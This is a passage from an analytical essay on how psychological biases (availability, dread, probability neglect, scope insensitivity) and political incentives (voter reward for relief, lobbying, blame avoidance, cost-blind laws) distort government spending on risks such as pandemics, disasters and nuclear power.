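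| Asteroids | About $300 million in the US | Fewer than 100 worldwide | $1.2 million to $60 million for NEO Surveyor, depending on how much risk it removes |

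## How people's judgments of risk distort spending

Air marshals cost 225 times as much per life saved as hardened cockpit doors. Mistakes about the risks might explain this gap, but differences in the value of the lives cannot. Psychologists have studied such mistakes since the 1970s, though other researchers have failed to reproduce some of their best-known results.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, explain how people's misjudgments of risk affect public spending. Governments have to respond to citizens' fears, and officials are prone to the same errors. Officials can also win credit for acting against even a tiny risk, which encourages what Zeckhauser and a colleague had earlier called "action bias".

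### Judging likelihood by what comes to mind

People use the availability heuristic when they judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who named it, demonstrated it in 1973 by reading students lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. When they asked 99 students which sex had appeared more often, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

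People often judge how common a risk is by how easily they remember examples. This usually works, because common things are easier to remember, but it fails when something else, such as news coverage, makes examples memorable. Slovic and his colleagues found that Americans thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases did, although diseases killed about 15 times as many.

Recent experience has a similar effect on what people buy. Sunstein (2002) reports in *Probability Neglect* that people who live on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. After an earthquake, the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply, then falls steadily as memories fade. Buying insurance after an earthquake can be sensible, because the earthquake may teach people something about their risk. Dropping it a few years later is harder to defend, because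 what they learned is still true.

Sunstein concludes that availability leads to too much control of small risks that people remember and too little control of large risks that they don't. Availability also predicts that budgets will jump after each disaster and then slowly decline, like the rise and fall of American pandemic funding after Covid-19.

People have no examples to remember of a threat that has never struck. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, argues that people misjudge and mismanage rare catastrophes partly for this reason. The title alludes to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource such as a fishery because each gains by taking more. Societies can learn from experience to cooperate over fisheries, but they cannot learn this way from a disaster that happens once. Wiener thinks this inability to learn, more than uncertainty about the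 risk, is the best reason to take precautions.

He also notices that the public tends to worry more than experts about familiar hazards but less about rare catastrophes. This fits the theory, but people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to make a career of studying it, which would produce the same pattern.

### Dread and the unknown

Availability cannot explain why people fear some hazards much more than others that appear in the news just as often. To study this, Slovic asked people to rate hazards on many qualities, such as whether the risk is voluntary and whether its effects are delayed. Many of the ratings were correlated, so he could reduce them to two dimensions, which his 1987 paper uses to map 81 hazards.

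| | Familiar, immediate, well understood | New, delayed or hard to observe |
|---|---|---|
| **High dread** | Nuclear war, nerve gas accidents | Nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste |
| **Low dread** | Bicycles, downhill skiing | Microwave ovens, water fluoridation |

A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they favoured. Dread predicted these demands on government better than the other dimension did. The other dimension matters more after an accident, because it affects how much people treat the accident as a warning.

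Nuclear power was at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality in an earlier survey of 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked it the riskiest of the 30, while experts ranked it 20th. The League members were thinking of a possible disaster, since they did not believe nuclear power killed many people in a normal year. The potential for disaster explains only part of the ratings, however, because few of the other activities could cause one.

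Researchers repeated the survey in 1987, almost a decade after the first, and got similar results. However, they were measuring a correlation, and people's feelings about a technology may come before their ratings of it. Efendic (2021) describes research in which people who learn that a technology has large benefits like it more and then judge its risks to be lower. Some of the dread people report may therefore be general dislike.

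People are also more willing to demand regulation of risks they dread than to pay for it. The British surveys found little willingness to pay extra for safer trains, despite people's dread of train accidents. Survey questions about stricter rules don't include a price, and voters rarely see one when a government regulates. So dread should raise spending most where the costs are hidden in the price of goods.

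### Probability neglect

Relying on availability leads people to misjudge how likely a danger is, but in probability neglect they may know the likelihood exactly and still hardly use it. Sunstein argues that when a danger arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and give too little weight to its probability.

His main evidence is an experiment in Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). Participants imagined a study with some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. Other participants faced a $20 penalty instead of a shock, and they would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance as a 1% chance.

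If $10 is the right price for avoiding a 99% chance of a shock, and payments should be proportional to probability, then avoiding a 1% chance is worth about 10 cents. The participants offered about 70 times that.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser then tested the idea on a real regulatory question, the control of arsenic in drinking water. They asked law students in Chicago and at Harvard how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk of either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. Half the students read only that the risk was of cancer, and the others read a description of a gruesome and very painful cancer. The table converts each median payment into a VSL.

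| Risk removed | Median payment, plain description | Implied VSL | Median payment, vivid description | Implied VSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $10 million | $100 | $10 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $25 | $25 million | $200 | $200 million |

For the smaller risk, a few vivid words multiplied the implied value of a life by eight, although the students presumably already knew that cancer deaths are often painful. But some groups had as few as 13 students, and the students had to choose from a list of amounts on which the lowest figure above zero was $25. Someone with a VSL of $10 million would want to pay $10 to remove the 1-in-1,000,000 risk, which was not an option. The list therefore exaggerated what people would pay to remove the smaller risk.

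Sunstein and Zeckhauser add that outrage can have the same effect as fear. In one study they describe, people responded identically to risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 from nuclear waste, but distinguished between risks of different sizes from radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. In another, people would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against all causes, including terrorism. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, observes that terrorists seem to understand this and can cause fear far out of proportion to the expected harm.

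#### How well the experiments have held up

Rottenstreich and Hsee also offered 40 people an imaginary choice between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. When the chance of getting either was 1%, 70% preferred the kiss, and when it was certain, 35% did. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this, by Klein and colleagues in 2018, and marks it as failed. Among their 7,218 participants, 47% preferred the kiss when it was unlikely and 51% when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction. Klein and colleagues did not repeat the shock question, but the same theory predicted the original kiss and shock results.

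Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007), in *A shocking experiment*, gave 37 volunteers real shocks to the foot. The volunteers chose between pairs of gambles, such as a 1-in-6 chance of a strong shock or a 1-in-3 chance of a weaker one. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight, w, people give to a probability p, with a formula from Tversky and Kahneman:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

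If γ is 1, people don't distort probabilities. The further γ falls below 1, the more they exaggerate small chances and understate large ones. The median estimate of γ was 0.685, almost the same as the 0.69 that Tversky and Kahneman found for imaginary losses of money.

Berns and colleagues' estimate of 0.685 implies that people treat a 1% chance as about 4% and a 99% chance as about 94%, so they should pay about 23 times as much to avoid the larger chance. In the survey with imaginary shocks, people would pay only 1.4 times as much. Berns and colleagues used no probability below 1 in 6, so applying their estimate to a 1% chance is an extrapolation. Still, their volunteers treated pain much as other people treat money, exaggerating small chances but not ignoring probability.

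*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) found a larger role for emotion. Forty students in Basel said how much they would pay to avoid side effects such as fever or insomnia. They then chose between drugs with different chances of causing those side effects, and between gambles in which they could lose the sums they had named. They picked the option with the better expected value 61% of the time for money but only 49% of the time for side effects, and on average they reversed 46% of their choices between the two versions. In a later study, the researchers tracked what information people looked at and found that people paid less attention to probabilities when the outcomes were side effects.

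Emotion may not be the only reason. According to *Valuing Money and Things*, outcomes other than money are harder to combine with a probability because they are usually not numbers. It is easy to work out 1% of $20, but it is not clear what 1% of a fever would be. If this is right, cost-benefit analysis corrects part of the error by giving a death a money value, which officials can multiply by its probability.

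The experiments are good evidence that people give too little weight to differences in probability when an outcome is frightening or hard to price. Sunstein does not claim that people ignore probability altogether, and he expects them to consider it more when they can see the drawbacks of neglecting it. He cites a study in which frequent flyers were less willing to accept airport delays in return for lower risk. Voters who demand a safety rule see very little of its cost, so neglecting probability probably does more damage in politics than in shopping.

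Probability neglect predicts overspending on unlikely dangers that people can picture. It also predicts that people will not demand much more protection if such a danger becomes far more likely, so a government that follows public alarm could then spend too little.

### Scope insensitivity

People can neglect the size of a harm as much as its probability. They show scope insensitivity when they value preventing a large harm barely more than preventing a small one. The best-known example comes from a legal dispute over oil spills. American governments can claim compensation from polluters for damage to wildlife, including the loss felt by people who will never see the animals. Economists estimate that loss with contingent valuation surveys, and after the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, large sums depended on whether these surveys worked.

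Migrating birds die in uncovered ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States. William Desvousges and his colleagues asked three groups what they would pay for nets over the ponds, and varied only the number of birds the nets would save each year.

| Birds saved a year | Average payment |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $88 |

People were willing to pay 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds. If they treated human deaths the same way, a government that followed their wishes would spend almost as much to prevent 2,000 deaths as to prevent 200,000.

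Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, disputes that people are generally insensitive to how much their money would protect. Kahneman had said that residents of Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all the lakes of Ontario than in one small region. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found a difference of 50%. He blames insensitive answers on poor surveys. For example, people who hear that a nature reserve will protect two of its five endangered species may reasonably assume that it will protect all five. People may also think in percentages when the researcher is counting birds. The bird questionnaire described the deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1% or about 2% of the birds, and these percentages are so small that they look much the same.

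Both sides had an interest in the answer, since Exxon sponsored a collection of research criticising the surveys and Carson had helped to develop them. Carson counts more than 30 tests that compared separate groups, so the argument should not rest on the bird study alone. His defence is limited, however, because economic theory requires only that people pay more for more of a good, by any amount. People can reasonably value the 200,000th bird less than the first, but governments say that each death averted is worth the same. A payment that rises by 50% when the number of deaths rises tenfold would break that rule badly.

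#### Numbness to mass death

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues found the same insensitivity in judgments about human lives (*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, 1997). People judged aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp to be more beneficial when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. The researchers called this "psychophysical numbing", by analogy with the way a candle seems brighter in a dark room than in a bright one.

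In another of their studies, people said how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. The median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. People were therefore willing to pay about $1,100 per life for the smaller disease but only $100 per life for the larger one.

In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues tried to repeat two of the original studies. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* records the results as mixed. Three attempts at one study produced the opposite effect, with people valuing the same number of lives more when more people were at risk. Numbing may therefore depend on how researchers ask the question, and relying on it to predict a budget would be rash.

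Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) propose in *Music, pandas, and muggers* that when people value something by calculation, twice as much is worth roughly twice as much to them, but when they value it by feeling, the amount makes little difference. In one of their experiments, people who saw each panda as a dot would give more to save four pandas than one, but people who saw photographs would give about the same. This predicts that a government's response to a risk will depend on whether it sees analysis or images of the risk first.

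### Identified victims

People may respond as strongly to a photograph of one panda as to photographs of four, and more strongly to a named person than to a statistic. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the public would send money for a six-year-old girl who needed an operation but would hardly notice a tax cut that let hospitals decline and caused more deaths. Researchers call this stronger response to a particular person the identifiable victim effect.

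In a 2007 study, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic tested whether people give more after reading about one hungry child than after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Students who had earned $5 for filling in a questionnaire could give some of it to a charity fighting hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, gave $2.38 on average, and those who read the statistics gave $1.14. Students who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seemed to reduce the sympathy that Rokia's story aroused.

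Later evidence is much weaker. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined the published experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and giving help, so identification explains about 0.25% of the variation in people's responses. Maier, Wong and Feldman then repeated the 2007 experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect.

Identifiable victims may influence governments even though they had weak effects in charity experiments. A heart transplant patient has a family that can call a newspaper, whereas nobody can name the child who will die because a hospital did not screen for sickle cell disease. Doctors and politicians who refuse a transplant must do so to someone's face. This could explain part of the 390-fold gap in cost that severity does not explain, even if people reading charity leaflets feel no special sympathy for a named victim. This explanation predicts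 that governments spend too much on rescue and too little on prevention.

### Extinction

When a government prevents a disaster that has never happened, nobody can identify the people it saved, and a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to mourn. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, because only extinction would prevent all future lives.

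Across their studies, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked more than 2,500 people, drawn from the British and American public and British students, to make a similar comparison. Most agreed that extinction was the worst outcome and that humanity should prevent it. But fewer than a quarter of those asked the basic question thought that the difference between near-extinction and extinction was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction.

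The researchers varied the question to find out why. More people thought extinction uniquely bad when the species was an animal, or when a catastrophe made everyone infertile without killing them. Reminding people of the long-term consequences had a similar effect, and most people agreed with Parfit when told that survivors would go on to build a very good world. The researchers conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering, and so neglect the future.

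If a catastrophe kills four-fifths of humanity, killing the remaining fifth raises the death toll by only a quarter. Someone who counts only present deaths is therefore right not to see extinction as uniquely bad. Ignoring future generations is a mistake only if they matter, and people who see extinction as uniquely bad after a short reminder seem to think they do. The public will probably support protection against mass death but see little reason to pay extra for measures that help some people survive.

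### How a fear becomes a rule

An individual's fear changes a budget only if many people share it and say so. In 1999 Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran described one way this happens, which they called an availability cascade. Someone publicly calls something dangerous. The danger then comes to mind more easily for those who hear this, so more people believe the claim and repeat it, and each repetition makes the danger even easier to recall. Activists, journalists and companies that benefit from the alarm can start or speed up a cascade, and Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs.

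Part of the process is sensible learning. Suppose that residents have no opinion about whether a waste site is dangerous, and that each has one private clue with a two-in-three chance of being right. The first two residents both say that the site is dangerous. A third has a clue that suggests it is safe, but she reasonably agrees with them because two clues outweigh one. She would have agreed whatever her clue was, so later residents learn nothing from her answer and agree for the same reason. If the site is safe, there is a one-in-nine chance that the first two residents are both wrong and the whole town follows them.

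Concern for reputation strengthens the effect, because a politician who doubts the danger may keep quiet to avoid seeming indifferent to sick children. The public then hears less disagreement than there is. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) had already set out a broader framework for explaining why risks that experts consider minor can cause great public concern and large economic costs.

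#### Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry is a good test of the theory because people already dreaded nuclear power. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, opened in cinemas on 16 March 1979. Twelve days later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About 140,000 people left the area, though the two million people living nearest received, on average, less radiation than a chest X-ray gives.

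After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing new plants for about a year. It then required changes to equipment, control rooms and operator training, and applied many of them to plants already half built. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected the construction costs of American reactors. The median cost per unit of capacity was nearly three times as high for reactors under construction at the time of the accident as for those already finished.

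Much of the increase had causes other than a cascade of fear. In Lovering and colleagues' figures, costs had already more than doubled among the plants finished before the accident. Growth in electricity demand slowed after the oil crisis of 1973, and utilities cancelled or delayed dozens of planned reactors before 1979. High interest rates then made each year of delay more expensive. The reactors still unfinished in 1979 included many of the slowest and most troubled projects, so they would have cost more than the finished ones anyway. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) traced more than two-thirds of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision, and much of this came from poor productivity on building sites.

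Defenders of the cascade explanation can reply that these causes overlap with regulation. Redesigning a half-built plant to meet a new rule adds to indirect costs, and so does having workers wait for an inspector. The public also feared nuclear power before 1979, so the earlier increases could reflect earlier alarm. But this reply makes the theory hard to test, because almost any growth in regulation can count as a cascade. A fair test would compare alarms that spread with equally dramatic ones that died out. Kahan and colleagues would add that people accept or reject a warning according to their values, so a cascade may spread through only part of the public.

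Some of the new spending was reasonable, such as the money for better training, because the operators had misread their instruments and shut off cooling water that the core needed. The accident probably made American reactors more expensive, but nobody has shown how much of the threefold difference it caused or how many lives the extra money saved. Any excess spending also led to deaths, because utilities that gave up on reactors often burned coal instead, and coal smoke kills people every year without producing a memorable event.

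### Why one threat gets money and another does not

The errors described here can be understood as affecting two steps, first whether people pay attention to a threat and then how much they want to spend on it. A threat gets attention when people can recall or picture an example, and it gets more if they dread the outcome or can blame someone. Once people are paying attention, the probability and the number of deaths have less influence than they should on how much protection they want. So the same voters can support a large increase in counterterrorism spending and let pandemic budgets shrink between outbreaks, even if they don't think terrorism is the deadlier threat.

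Asteroids are a useful check, because governments pay to find them although no disaster has drawn attention to them. In July 1994, astronomers watched the pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. Two films about impacts came out in 1998, the year NASA set its goal for finding the largest asteroids. Scientists had proposed a survey before the comet hit, so the pictures were not the only cause, but they helped people visualize an unprecedented danger.

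In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein suggests that governments could deliberately remind people of cases in which things went wrong, so that they prepare for dangers they would otherwise neglect. Such reminders work equally well for dangers that do not deserve the money. Wiener wants any precaution against rare catastrophes to come with careful analysis, because a measure against one disaster can make another more likely.

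## How politics and law distort spending

Even if voters judged every risk correctly, a country could still spend its money badly, because politicians and officials write the budgets and regulations. They work within laws that earlier politicians wrote, and the choices that help them keep their jobs do not always save the most lives.

### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

A government can spend money before a flood, on levees, or after it, on payments to people who lost their homes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether Americans reward presidents equally for both. For almost every US county, they collected the vote share of the president's party in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, the damage from natural disasters, and federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They divided the spending into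 relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. Relief averaged $3.05 billion a year and preparedness $195 million.

They then compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings between elections. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of a county's vote. On average, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

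Voters would be right to ignore preparedness if it did not work, so Healy and Malhotra also compared it with the damage in later years. When a county received 1% more preparedness money over two presidential terms, damage in the next term was 0.105% lower. For the whole country, that gives:

Damage avoided = 0.00105 × $47.0 billion = $49.4 million

Cost of 1% more preparedness = 0.01 × $670 million = $6.7 million

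Damage avoided per dollar = $49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million = about $7.37

A levee keeps preventing damage after the next election. Healy and Malhotra included these later benefits, reducing them each year by 4% for interest and 6% for wear, and estimated that each dollar spent avoids about $15 of damage.

Healy and Malhotra's $15 estimate is rough, with a standard error that implies a range of about $3 to $27. It is also an average, and they expect the next dollar to achieve less because governments probably build the most urgent projects first. On the other hand, it counts only damage to property and crops, not deaths. Even $3 would have been a good return, so the argument that the United States spent too little on preparedness still holds.

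Short memories do not seem to explain why voters behaved this way. Healy and Malhotra found that money spent in the year before an election won about as many votes as money spread over three years. Confusion over which president deserves the credit does not seem to explain it either, because voters also ignored projects that began and finished within one term. The clearest pattern was that relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, while relief that paid for clearing debris won none. Voters may therefore understand disaster risk well and still reward politicians for direct payments.

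Presidents' spending was consistent with this. Counties received 1.8% more relief on average for each additional percentage point of their vote that had gone to the president's party, but preparedness money showed no such pattern. Federal relief rose from 11 cents per dollar of damage before the 1988 election to 59 cents before the 2004 election. Over the same period, preparedness spending fell from 28 cents per dollar of relief to 5 cents.

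### What voters want and what they notice

Studies in other countries have found similar behaviour. PoliSciData's *Voter Gratitude Persists* summarises research on Germany's 2002 Elbe flood, which found that the government's response gained the ruling party 7 percentage points in the affected areas and that a quarter of that gain lasted until the 2005 election. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2024) studied French towns between 2008 and 2020 and found that a disaster lowered a mayor's chance of re-election. Prevention plans reduced the harm to the town's finances, but voters did not reward mayors for them.

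French mayors therefore have only a weak reason to prevent disasters. If a mayor builds defences against a once-in-50-years flood, the chance that they will be needed during a six-year term is only about one in nine. The mayor has to raise the money now, but most of the political benefit goes to successors.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that election results cannot show what voters want. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021, and 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors running for re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and some of whom had refused to. Paying for prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as paying for relief. In a second survey in 2023, when Covid-19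 was less on people's minds, respondents still strongly preferred prevention.

The survey may overstate support for prevention, because it defined prevention as spending "to prevent a future disaster", which assumes the money works. Real voters may doubt this. Hartmann, in *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness*, asked people in rural Malawi to choose between imaginary candidates and found that they rewarded relief more than preparedness. He attributes this to their low expectations of preparedness, since they valued it when it was effective.

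Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Americans approved 9 of the 11 disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures put on the ballot between 1990 and 2022. That is 82%, compared with 75% for measures from state legislatures in general, but with only 11 votes the difference is less than one measure. Some of the votes followed a disaster. Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, and supporters mentioned Katrina in their ballot argument.

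The findings are consistent if voters like prevention but rarely hear that anyone has paid for it. Gilens and colleagues told their respondents what each governor had done, whereas a levee that holds seldom makes the news. Voters do seem to reward prevention when it is easy to see. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of up to $1 million each under a well-publicised programme called Project Impact. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to the party in those counties than elsewhere, although Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other causes. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez (2025), in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, found that a programme to help Mexico City households cope with water shortages, a benefit the households could see for themselves, won votes for the party that ran it.

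Politicians also misread their voters. Gilens and colleagues cite Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor's finding that American state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. If so, legislators will not publicise their prevention work, voters will not hear about it, and the next election will seem to confirm that voters don't care about prevention.

### Pandemic budgets before and after Covid-19

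Disasters can make prevention popular for a while. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began to strengthen the city's levees. Officials postponed completion from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

Emergent BioSolutions, which sells vaccines to the American government, similarly describes pandemic funding as "a cycle of panic and neglect" in its *PAHPA Position Paper* (2023). The company has an interest in steadier funding, but many public health experts use the same phrase. *The U.S. Government and Global Health Security*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, tracks what the United States spent on helping other countries prepare for epidemics, and its figures can be used to test this description.

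| Fiscal year | American spending on other countries' preparedness | Recent emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Typical year shortly before Covid-19 | $400 million to $500 million | None |
| 2015 | $1.34 billion | Ebola |
| 2021 | $1.67 billion | Covid-19 |
| 2022 | $1.24 billion | Covid-19 |
| 2023 | $1.49 billion | Covid-19 |

Spending clearly rises during panics, but the neglect afterward is only partial. Much of the money in 2015 and 2021 came from one-off emergency laws, and spending fell when it ran out. Regular budgets meanwhile grew. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, had $54 million for this work in 2013 and $293 million in 2023. Each emergency seems to have left normal spending somewhat higher than before, at least until the Trump administration began restructuring foreign aid in 2025.

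At home, the money also tended to arrive after the danger had appeared. Congress created a reserve fund in 2018 so that the CDC could respond quickly to outbreaks. According to the Government Accountability Office, Congress put $800 million into the fund between 2019 and 2023, including $600 million in 2020, after Covid-19 had begun, and an average of $50 million in each of the other four years. During the Zika outbreak of 2016, Congress took months to approve the money the White House had requested in February. HSToday reports that officials meanwhile diverted funds from the Ebola response, and that Congress did not replace the money.

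Political interest in pandemic preparedness faded quickly, even while Covid-19 was still killing people. President Biden asked for $30 billion for preparedness in 2021, and by August congressional Democrats were considering cutting $25 billion of it, according to Common Dreams' *'Stunning': Democrats Considering Major Cuts to Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2021). In 2022 Congress passed a $1.5 trillion spending package but dropped $15 billion for Covid-19, according to The Week's *A lack of pandemic funding means 'playing with an infectious disease fire'*. The main preparedness law expired in September 2023, and Congress had not renewed it by the following January.

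Since then, most budgets have stayed level. Funding for developing and stockpiling vaccines, drugs and other emergency supplies was $3.135 billion in 2025 and $3.208 billion in 2026, according to ASPR (2026), the federal agency responsible for preparedness. The CDC's core budget for 2026 is $9.227 billion, 0.2% less than in 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Even so, the CDC lost about 28% of its staff between late 2024 and May 2026, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). For 2027 the White House has proposed cutting ASPR's budget by $355 million and ending the programme that helps hospitals prepare for emergencies (ASPR, *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*).

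Some opposition to preparedness spending comes from objections to how the government handled Covid-19, rather than from forgetting the pandemic. Healio's *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic* (2024) reports that in 2023, 19 Republican members of Congress wrote that the preparedness law should not come to a vote without reforms. They wanted funding to return to its level before Covid-19, and they accused public health officials of tyranny and incompetence. So a disaster can reduce support for preparedness as well as raise it, which the idea of panic and neglect leaves out.

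Whether the current level is too low is a separate question. In July 2026, federal health agencies estimated that they needed $53.5 billion over three years and would get $20 billion if funding stayed flat (CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*). Agencies are likely to ask for plenty when they would receive the money. But closing the gap would cost about $11.2 billion a year, which would break even at the official value of a statistical life if it averted about 790 expected deaths a year, less than 6% of the average annual American toll from pandemics since 1918. The extra funding could therefore be worth its cost even if it were much less effective than the agencies hope.

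### Who lobbies for protection

Preparedness is also at a disadvantage because the people it would save do not know who they are. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise far more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. If a programme costs each American $3 a year and brings one industry $1 billion, the industry will hire lobbyists, but hardly any taxpayers will write to Congress.

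Defence has many groups of this kind. Missile submarines cost each American about $29 in 2025, but the money supports shipyards, suppliers and the towns around them. In 2012 the Army told Congress that it did not need more upgraded Abrams tanks for several years. Congress paid for them anyway, and members from Ohio defended the plant in Lima that did the work. Closing a plant and reopening it later is expensive, so they had a real argument, but members from states without a tank plant had less reason to make it.

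Military bases show the effect more clearly. After Congress tightened the rules for closing them in 1977, the Pentagon closed no major bases for about a decade, because members of Congress protected those in their own districts. In 1988 Congress assigned an independent commission to choose which bases to close, and allowed itself only to accept or reject the whole list. Five rounds of closures up to 2005 shut more than 100 major bases. Members had apparently been willing to let bases close, as long as nobody could say they had voted to close one in their own district.

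Defence also has a named adversary. A general can show Congress a photograph of a Chinese missile, and a rival's spending gives a rough standard for how much is enough, which governments lack when deciding how much to spend on protection against a virus.

Pandemic preparedness has some lobbyists, mostly from companies that make vaccines and drugs. The Alliance for Biosecurity's *FY 2026 Appropriations Requests* (2025) asked for about $4.4 billion for the four largest budget lines in 2026, and Congress provided $3.2 billion, only 2% more than the year before. The lobby is weak, and it mostly asks for products such as vaccines, since few companies gain when a county hires someone to track outbreaks.

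Organised groups can also push for prevention that protects them while harming others. *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, a working paper on American levees, estimates that a levee raises the value of the homes it protects by 3% to 4%. It also lowers the value of nearby homes by an estimated 1% to 5%, because it sends floodwater towards them. The protected owners have good reason to campaign for the levee whether or not it reduces damage overall.

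When an industry has to pay for safety, lobbying reduces protection. A limit on a power plant's emissions costs a few companies a great deal and slightly lowers millions of people's risk of heart disease, so each company has more reason to lobby than any one person protected. Lobbying should therefore lead to too much spending on protection that companies sell and too little on protection they have to pay for.

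### Blame

Officials who do not need votes or campaign money still want to avoid blame. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians work harder to avoid blame than to earn credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains.

Air marshals cost $900 million a year and save very few lives, but keeping them is the safe choice for an official deciding whether to cut them. If the official cuts them and nothing happens, the country saves less than $3 per person and nobody notices. If hijackers then seize a plane, a committee will ask why it had no marshal on board, even if it would not have had one before the cuts. The official will not face a hearing about people who die on the roads because they drove to avoid airport queues.

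Blame can also come too late to prevent harm. Kerr County, Texas, gave up plans for a better flood warning system because of the cost, according to Governing. In July 2025, floods in the region killed more than 100 people, and the decision became national news. Few people outside the county had criticised it before then, and some other county has probably made the same decision unnoticed.

This makes blame a much stronger motive when people can connect a death to a decision. Fear of blame should lead governments to spend too much on preventing a repeat of a famous failure, and too little on hazards that kill people one at a time or that many agencies share. Several American agencies share responsibility for pandemic preparedness, and Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that this keeps the government from setting clear priorities. It also lets each agency blame the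 others after a pandemic.

### Laws that forbid counting the cost

Sometimes the law forbids officials to weigh costs against lives. The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set limits for common pollutants that protect public health "with an adequate margin of safety". Trucking companies and other businesses challenged new limits on ozone and fine particles, arguing that the agency should have considered the cost. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets these limits, though states may do so when they decide how to meet them.

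The Court had ruled similarly on workplaces in a 1981 case about cotton dust. The workplace safety law requires OSHA to protect workers from toxic substances as far as is "feasible", and the justices held that this rules out a cost-benefit test. Feasible means roughly what an industry can do without ruin, so the limit depends more on the industry's wealth than on the number of lives at stake. This helps explain why OSHA's rules on carcinogens were among the most expensive that Morrall found.

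Other laws require regulators to compare costs and benefits. Since 1996, the Safe Drinking Water Act has required the EPA to estimate the costs and benefits of new limits, and has allowed it to choose a looser limit when the benefits of the strictest feasible one would not justify its costs. The EPA used this power in 2001, when it set the limit for arsenic at 10 parts per billion even though it judged 3 to be feasible. OSHA has no such power over arsenic in workplace air. Americans' protection from arsenic therefore depends partly on whether they are exposed through drinking water or through air at work, because Congress wrote the two laws at different times.

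A law that ignores costs does not always lead to waste. Fine particles kill so many people that even strict limits on them may be cost-effective. When the EPA tightened its limit in 2024, it estimated up to $77 of health benefits for every dollar of cost, although it could not legally use that estimate to choose the limit. Ignoring costs does the most damage when few people are exposed or when a regulator has already removed most of the risk.

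### The EPA stops pricing some deaths

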